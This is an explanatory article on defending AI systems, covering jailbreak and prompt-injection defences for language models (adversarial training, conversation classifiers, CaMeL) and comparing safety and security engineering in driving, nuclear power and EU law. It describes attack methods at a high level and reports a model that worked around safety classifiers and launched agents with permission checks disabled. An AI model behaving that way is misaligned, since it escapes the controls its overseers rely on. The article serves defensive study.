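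In the worst case, adding a simple written warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. In the calendar test, the strongest attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% of the time on the trained Gemini 2.5 with the warning. But the warning can also stop users from sharing private information with people they trust, and the researchers expect it to work less well against more complex attacks.

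### Training on altered activations

Researchers can avoid the problem of discrete text by attacking a model's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. These can change by any amount, so the attacker can follow gradients within a Euclidean budget, just as with pixels. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. The attacker searches for the change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely:

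$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Training then updates the model to give the harmless answer $y$ despite this change. In practice, the researchers altered activations at four layers at once.

The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column combines refusal training with changes to both the token representations and the inner layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the inner layers.

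| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful answers, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmful answers, strongest of five attacks | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, an earlier method that generated attack strings during training took more than 700 times as much computation as the combined method and did no better on most measures. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the trained Llama 3 by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

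The approach is interesting for safety because developers don't need to know which prompt will cause a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues also used it to remove backdoors (harmful behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off) without knowing the trigger. The approach requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it can't address a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker takes 16 steps of projected gradient descent for each training example.

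### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Developers can train a separate classifier to stop harmful exchanges instead of making the model itself resist attacks. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are based on a written list of what is harmful and what is allowed. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), developers use the list to generate large amounts of artificial training text, so when a new threat appears, they can update the classifiers by changing the list. The original system had one classifier for prompts and another that checked the answer as the model wrote it. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real queries.

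In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, because some answers look harmless when read without the prompt. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. The single classifier was more robust but took 50% more computation than their version of the old pair.

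They then cut the cost with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the main model has already computed. If $\psi$ is the list of activations at one token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot\psi + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ converts any score into a value between 0 and 1. During training, the program averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one misleading token doesn't trigger an alarm. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters.

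The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those, the final score combines both outputs. The probe's errors were less similar to the larger classifier's than a separate language model's errors were, so combining the probe with the classifier gave more protection. Engineers hope to get the same benefit from using different sensors.

The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues built or rebuilt.

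| System | Computation, relative to old pair | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

To measure resistance to attack, testers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A failure counted as high-risk if one strategy got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk failure in the final system, and no strategy worked on all eight questions.

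One failure is too few to rank the systems reliably. At the old pair's failure rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions, the payments to testers and the protected models also changed during the work. Experts outside the paid programme found strategies that worked on all the questions against the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

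Even successful attacks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had evaded the old classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that harm the model's abilities less.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million queries, including any that were justified. The stricter perplexity filter would reject about 89,000 of a million ordinary test prompts. The classifiers do better partly because they detect harmful content instead of unusual text.

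### Classifiers in use in 2026

The low refusal rate came from a system with a narrow target, and developers have since had to cover more topics. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos relaxes some of them for approved organisations. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the filters as quite sensitive and quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no fallback, so safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5%. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%.

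The safeguards also missed a jailbreak that led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then added a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This result is little evidence that the classifier would block new techniques.

Anthropic then had to reduce wrongful refusals. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking work with both harmless and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also says that the cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests because the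 model's greater abilities justified a wider safety margin.

The newest version still needs this outer layer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to everyone.

Resistance to prompt injection has also improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result until then on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. It called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of hidden instructions. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. If that is the rate per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would still have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

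### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

A classifier can only stop attacks it recognises. Security engineers often assume that some attacks will go unrecognised, so they limit what those attacks can do. A browser, for example, lets an unknown web page run its own code but doesn't let that code read the user's files. Designers of AI agents can likewise limit what an agent can do in response to the text it reads.

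CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by separating the user's request from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Tom the agenda from Maria's last email:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches Maria's email, extracts the agenda, looks up Tom's address and sends him the agenda.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the agenda, but it can't use any tools.
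3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a rule, such as whether text from Maria's email may go to Tom.

Now suppose an attacker has hidden in Maria's email an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. The planning model never reads the instruction. The second model may be fooled, but it can only return a wrong agenda. The program contains no step that looks up the passport number, and Tom's address comes from the user's contacts, so the attacker can't change the recipient.

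*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent has blanket permission to send email, an injected instruction can make it leak private data in a plausible message. CaMeL instead checks each action based on where its data came from. It also works without access to the model's parameters.

The protection has limits. An attacker can still falsify the agenda that Tom receives. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to whatever address Maria's email gives, the untrusted text determines the recipient, so the software has to block the action or ask the user. If the user says "do what Maria asks", the planning model can't write a complete program without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules, and strict rules block legitimate tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of Python make it hard to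 prove in advance where information will flow.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini* recommends such designs in addition to adversarial training, because even a well-trained model can act against its user's intentions.

Restrictions on actions are also promising for safety, because they apply whatever causes the mistake. If a model misreads an email and tries to send a medical record outside a hospital, a rule against such transfers stops it whether or not the email contains an attack. But a rule can't catch every accident. If the user knows two people called Tom and the planning model picks the wrong one, the message may still be sent because both addresses are permitted.

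### What a beaten guardrail can still prevent

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used attacks adapted to each defence to defeat twelve published language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. None of the twelve is therefore enough on its own against a determined attacker. The results don't show how the defences perform when nobody is attacking.

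Qi and colleagues argue that people should judge guardrails separately for accidental harm and for deliberate attacks. They hold that training models to refuse harmful requests and filtering prompts and answers have reduced accidental harm, even though attackers can get around both. They compare this with the image defence that attackers defeated but that still made labels more stable under ordinary disturbances. They give no measurements of the benefit for language models.

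Some experiments provide indirect evidence. In the paraphrasing test, Vicuna answered 5% of plain harmful requests and Alpaca 95%, although both descend from the same LLaMA model. Under attack, the rates were much closer, at 79% and 96%, so Vicuna's tendency to refuse gave it little protection. The two models differ in other ways too, so comparing one model before and after refusal training is cleaner. In Llama 3, this training eliminated harmful answers to plain requests and reduced the success of four of the five attacks, but it made the fifth, PAIR, more successful.

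These experiments measure casual misuse, where a user openly asks for something harmful, rather than accidental harm. A better test of accidental harm would count harmful answers given to people who did not want them, such as wrong advice about medicines. It would also have to count unnecessary refusals. A guardrail that prevents 50 accidental harms in a million requests may be worth using if it causes 500 unnecessary refusals, but hardly if it causes 89,000.

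Agents can also cause harm without an attacker, and they sometimes get around guardrails themselves. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with permission checks switched off. In these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Guardrails against accidents may therefore need some of the tamper resistance that security engineers demand. For example, permission checks could run in software that the agent can't change.

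## When is it sound to carry a method from one field to another?

Developers of language models borrowed defences from image recognition and computer security, with mixed results. The argument for borrowing is that engineers train networks for driving, medical imaging, speech recognition, malware detection and conversation in much the same way, using gradients to lower an average loss over many examples. Networks trained alike probably share weaknesses, so a fault found in one field is a reason to check for it in the others, and a remedy that works in one may work elsewhere.

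There is good evidence that different networks share faults. Attacks made on one network often fool others with different designs, and Pei and colleagues used the same search method to find errors in networks for images, driving and malware detection. Acting on a warning also carries little risk, since the worst outcome is a test that finds nothing.

However, a countermeasure borrowed from another field can make a system worse, as adversarial training often does in fog. Abrecht and colleagues make a similar distinction for automated driving. They expect a list of safety concerns to be useful across projects, but think countermeasures usually have to be adapted to each system and task.

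### Three questions about a borrowed remedy

Three questions help an engineer judge whether a remedy will survive the move:

- Do the faults in the two fields have the same cause?
- Do the two fields measure success in the same way?
- Has anyone tested the remedy again in its new setting?

The best way to show that faults share a cause is to remove the cause and see which faults disappear. For example, when Kindermans and Staats trained their curve-reading network on noisy images, most of the errors caused by attacks disappeared.

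Even when a weakness has the same cause in two fields, the possible changes to the input may differ. An attacker can't alter a program's code as freely as a photograph's pixels, because the program still has to run. A malware detector therefore needs a defence built around changes that keep programs working.

Measures of success differ because security researchers usually count every error equally, while the harm from an accident depends on the situation. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, describe a car travelling at 30 km/h whose network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The usual scores treat this error like missing someone directly in front of the car. Suppose one detector misses 2% of pedestrians, all more than 200 metres away, and another misses 1%, spread evenly over all distances. The first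 is safer in slow town traffic despite its worse score.

Re-testing a method in the new field matters because its results in the old one may not predict how well it will work there. Diffusion purifiers, for example, looked strong in early tests against attacks, but one of them lowered accuracy on inputs with ordinary corruptions.

### Planning for an opponent

Qi and colleagues give the strongest reason for caution. They argue that accidental risks stay fairly stable once identified, so with enough data engineers can usually estimate reasonably well how often they occur. But attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do next.

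Suppose a driving network has two faults, and an engineer has time to fix only one. A low sun at a certain angle triggers the first in one drive in 10,000, and nobody can cause it on purpose. A rare pattern on a road sign triggers the second in one drive in a million, but anyone can print the pattern, and it works every time. In a million drives without attackers, the sun causes about 100 errors and the pattern causes one. If attackers display the pattern on a share $q$ of drives, it causes about

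$$1 + 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

errors. The pattern becomes the worse fault once $q$ exceeds about one in 10,000.

The engineer can measure how often the sun is low, but $q$ depends on what attackers know and stand to gain. $q$ can also rise when the engineer fixes other faults, because an attacker may then turn to this one. A security engineer therefore has to plan as if somebody will use the pattern.

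This difference also affects how the two fields judge a defence. One successful adaptive attack can discredit a security defence, whereas a safety measure that prevents most accidents is valuable even if it sometimes fails. Qi and colleagues warn that a team focused on strong attackers may neglect simple measures that would prevent accidents, while a team focused on accidents may overlook an easy attack. They counted 299 uses of "safety" and only five of "security" in a 2023 report on one of Meta's Llama language models.

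Qi and colleagues give watermarking as an example of a method that works in one setting and fails in another. A developer hides a statistical mark in AI-generated text or images so that software can recognise them. The mark is useful as long as nobody tries to remove it, but a determined person can reword the text until the mark is gone. Qi and colleagues observe that lawmakers write rules suited to cases where nobody tries to remove the mark, then expect those rules to solve the problem of people who do.

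The causes of accidents can change over time, as attacks do. Willers and colleagues list such change as a safety concern because new vehicles with unfamiliar shapes keep appearing. Abrecht and colleagues add electric scooters, whose riders an older network would generally classify as pedestrians. Safety engineers therefore can't rely on old frequencies indefinitely. But scooter riders aren't searching for the network's weak points, so engineers who monitor the roads and retrain the network have a reasonable chance of keeping up.

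### Separate toolboxes

Lin and colleagues argue for keeping safety and security distinct because each has its own methods. Safety researchers test how systems behave in rare conditions and whether their goals match what people want. Security researchers model attackers, control access and use cryptography. Lin and colleagues also argue that a clear boundary helps funders decide which risk they are paying to reduce and helps regulators set requirements. For safety, regulators might require testing before release; for security, they might require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans.

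Several applications illustrate the division between accidental failures and deliberate attacks. A medical network may misread an X-ray because the image is flawed or because someone tampered with the network's training data. A sudden downpour may obscure a car's view, or an attacker may send the car false location signals. Training on more pictures of rain would help with the downpour but not with the false signals.

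A framework for managing safety risks can leave out security. According to Qi and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration already had such a framework for medical devices, but it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that device makers considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022.

Accidents and attacks are less clearly separated inside a neural network, where the same training can change how it responds to both. Lin and colleagues accept this and want engineers to consider both from the start of a design. They also warn that a fix for one can cause problems with the other. For example, making a model easier to inspect helps engineers find faults but may also help attackers.

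### How nuclear engineers divided the work

The nuclear industry has long experience of treating safety and security separately. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 International Atomic Energy Agency report by two of its advisory groups, describes this history. Governments mostly regarded reactor safety as a national matter until the Chernobyl accident in 1986. They adopted two international safety conventions that year and two more in the 1990s. Security rules began with the fear that someone would steal material for a bomb, and governments strengthened them after the terrorist attacks of 2001.

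The two sides also plan for different events. For safety, a plant's operator works out a "design basis accident" and shows that the plant could withstand it without unacceptable radiation. For security, the government defines a "design basis threat", which describes how many attackers there are, what weapons and explosives they have, and whether they have inside help. The design basis threat serves much the same purpose as a threat model in machine learning, and the design basis accident resembles a list of conditions that a network must handle.

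Safety and security also differ in openness. Safety improves when operators share what went wrong, but details of security arrangements can help an attacker. Qi and colleagues report that, for this reason, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology. Translation added to the difficulty, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security.

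Some methods work for both safety and security. Backup equipment in a separate room protects a reactor against a fire and also makes a saboteur's job harder. Probabilistic assessment, which started in nuclear safety, is becoming useful in security. The frequency of attacks remains uncertain, but an analyst might still estimate how likely guards are to stop a particular group of attackers. The part of the method that depends on equipment and people therefore carries over.

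The advisory groups want closer cooperation, including a shared glossary, a common process for writing standards, and training in which safety and security experts teach each other. They don't think the two sets of basic principles can simply be merged, because security needs some rules of its own. In 2009 a task force proposed that the agency eventually combine its safety and security publications, but this had not happened by 2023. The groups' recommendations don't necessarily represent the agency's position.

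Machine-learning teams could similarly share staff and vocabulary but keep separate lists of accidents and attacks. They would start with less knowledge than nuclear engineers, who have decades of records on how pumps and valves fail, because nobody has comparable records for a new driving network in an unfamiliar city.

### Speech recognition started with everyday noise

Unlike image researchers, speech researchers took up everyday noise before adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that speech researchers concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind instead of adversarial audio, because everyday noise was always present and still unsolved. Wind can keep a phone from understanding its owner, which makes it a poor product even if nobody ever attacks it.

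Histogram equalisation, a method used for noisy speech, later helped with images. It adjusts a signal so that its values follow a more standard distribution, which can reduce differences between recordings made in different conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cited its success in speech when they tried a version for photographs, which reduced ResNet-50's corruption error.

This transfer does well on all three questions. In both fields, part of the problem is that a disturbance shifts the overall distribution of the signal's values. Both fields also measure average performance under everyday disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich retested the method on 15 kinds of image corruption. The retest was necessary because an image denoiser that sounded just as promising had increased the corruption error.

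Preparing a system for everyday noise does much less to protect it from attackers. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network with random noise, it still misclassified most digits that had been altered to fool it. Speech engineers who have made a system reliable in traffic noise should therefore test it separately against audio designed to fool it.

### Two analyses of the same weakness

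Car engineers already have standard procedures for analysing accidents and attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies both kinds of procedure to the five network weaknesses that Sämann and colleagues had listed. Its example is a network that finds objects in camera images and passes the results to the software that plans the car's path.

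The hazard analysis follows ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard in three ways:

- **Severity** is how badly people could be hurt.
- **Exposure** is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters.
- **Controllability** is how easily a driver or someone else can prevent the harm.

Together, these ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from level A to level D. The lowest risks need no special level. A hazard with the highest severity and exposure gets level D if it is hard to control and level C if a driver can normally control it.

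The threat analysis follows ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for automotive cybersecurity. It combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry it out. Feasibility replaces exposure, so the analysis considers an attacker's abilities instead of how often the car encounters a situation by chance.

The table summarises the main accident and one attack for each weakness, with the risk level that Pavlitska and colleagues gave the attack.

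| Weakness | Accident | Attack | Attack risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Rapid scene changes slow the network down | Medium |
| Explainability | Engineers can't find a hidden fault | An attacker causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
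| Plausibility | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | An object that makes no sense in the scene misleads the car | Medium |
| Robustness | The network misreads a crafted input | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | High |

Implausible outputs show why the same weakness can rank differently in the two analyses. In the hazard analysis, a network might report a nonexistent obstacle and make the car swerve or brake. Pavlitska and colleagues judge that a driver may be able to regain control and consider the overall effect on safety relatively low. The resulting safety goal is to check that outputs are physically plausible before the car acts on them.

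An attacker can design an input to pass such checks. Suppose the car rejects any pedestrian who appears to be four metres tall or floating. This rule prevents many accidental errors, but an attacker could project an image of a normal-sized person onto the road. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore rate the weakness as a greater concern for security. They still rate the risk as medium, lower than that of a sticker attack, because they think monitoring can detect such objects.

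The safety rating depends on an assumption about the driver. The analysis covers cars at automation levels 3 and 4, and a level 4 car has to handle failures without a driver's help. Pavlitska and colleagues give robustness the worst controllability rating for this reason. If they applied the same reasoning to false obstacles, the plausibility hazard would be rated harder to control and might need stricter safety requirements.

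The robustness row has a larger gap. Its hazard is a misreading caused by a crafted input, so the accident column also describes an attack. Rain, dirt and insects on the lens need a separate entry because a remedy for stickers may not help with them. Adversarial training, suggested as one response to stickers, could conflict with the separate safety goal of detecting objects reliably in varied conditions. A joint analysis would be more useful if engineers checked every proposed remedy against both columns.

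Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the risk levels are their own judgements and don't come from accident data or a wider panel of experts. The procedure is therefore more useful as an example of a joint analysis than as evidence of how dangerous each weakness is.

### Adversarial defences in a safety argument

A safety case has to connect each defence to a particular danger. Willers and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch listed nine safety concerns about deep networks and ten ways to reduce them. One concern is brittleness, which covers noise, weather, rotation and adversarial examples. They list adversarial defences only under this concern, alongside reliable confidence estimates, testing, close analysis of test results, and regular updates. They don't list them as a remedy for unrepresentative training data or rare critical situations.

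Willers and colleagues want developers to choose a threat model first and justify it. An attacker who changes individual pixel values needs access to the image data inside the car, which is hard to get on many cars, so they think developers can probably neglect this threat. A sticker in the street can affect every passing car that uses a vulnerable network, so it deserves more attention. Most of the defences studied so far were built for pixel changes, so developers have to adapt and re-test them.

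Suppose a developer wants to argue that stickers won't make a car drive through a stop sign. Following this approach, the argument would need several parts:

1. The developer states how large the stickers can be and where an attacker can put them, and explains why this range is realistic.
2. The developer trains the network on images with such stickers.
3. Testers design new stickers against the finished system and measure how often the car misses the sign.
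4. They also compare the system's performance before and after the training on clean signs and in bad weather.
5. The developer explains what the car will do if the network still misses a sign, such as using a map or another sensor.

A team that treats stickers purely as a security problem can easily omit the fourth part. But if the new training makes the car miss more signs in fog, it weakens the overall safety case even if every sticker attack fails.

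In 2020, Willers and colleagues considered only two kinds of defence somewhat effective and accepted by researchers: adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and training that gives a provable limit on the damage from small changes to the input. They also suggested detectors that trigger a safe response, but noted that developers would have to show that the detectors themselves resist attack.

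They did not settle how much protection is enough. A developer can test a car and find that it misses one attacked sign in 100, but often can't calculate whether that rate is acceptable. They hoped engineers would gather experience and agree on limits through standards. Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to 14 concerns and reported that the approach had influenced work on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

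### What standards and law require

Pavlitska and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024, as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning among the standards they reviewed. It covers robustness and generalisation, and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on altered versions of existing examples). All three can help with accidents or attacks, depending on how engineers use them.

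The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for accidental faults and attacks. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under cybersecurity, it lists measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data or models. A company therefore can't rely only on a good result against attackers to show that a system will cope with ordinary faults.

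These requirements don't apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the main rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
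- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as many medical devices.

Pavlitska and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example of a high-risk use under the Act, but Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. Cars fall mainly under the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws, though the Act requires the Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A medical imaging company may therefore have to meet Article 15 itself, while a carmaker will face similar requirements only if they become part of vehicle law.

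Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including large language models, to carry out adversarial testing, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and assess and reduce large-scale risks. It has no separate robustness requirement like the one in Article 15.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the law sets no minimum for accuracy in fog or under attack. The article also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how these legal terms relate to machine-learning research, to help the people who write the standards and benchmarks. Until they agree on limits, developers have to justify their own for each system, as Willers and colleagues recommended for threat models.
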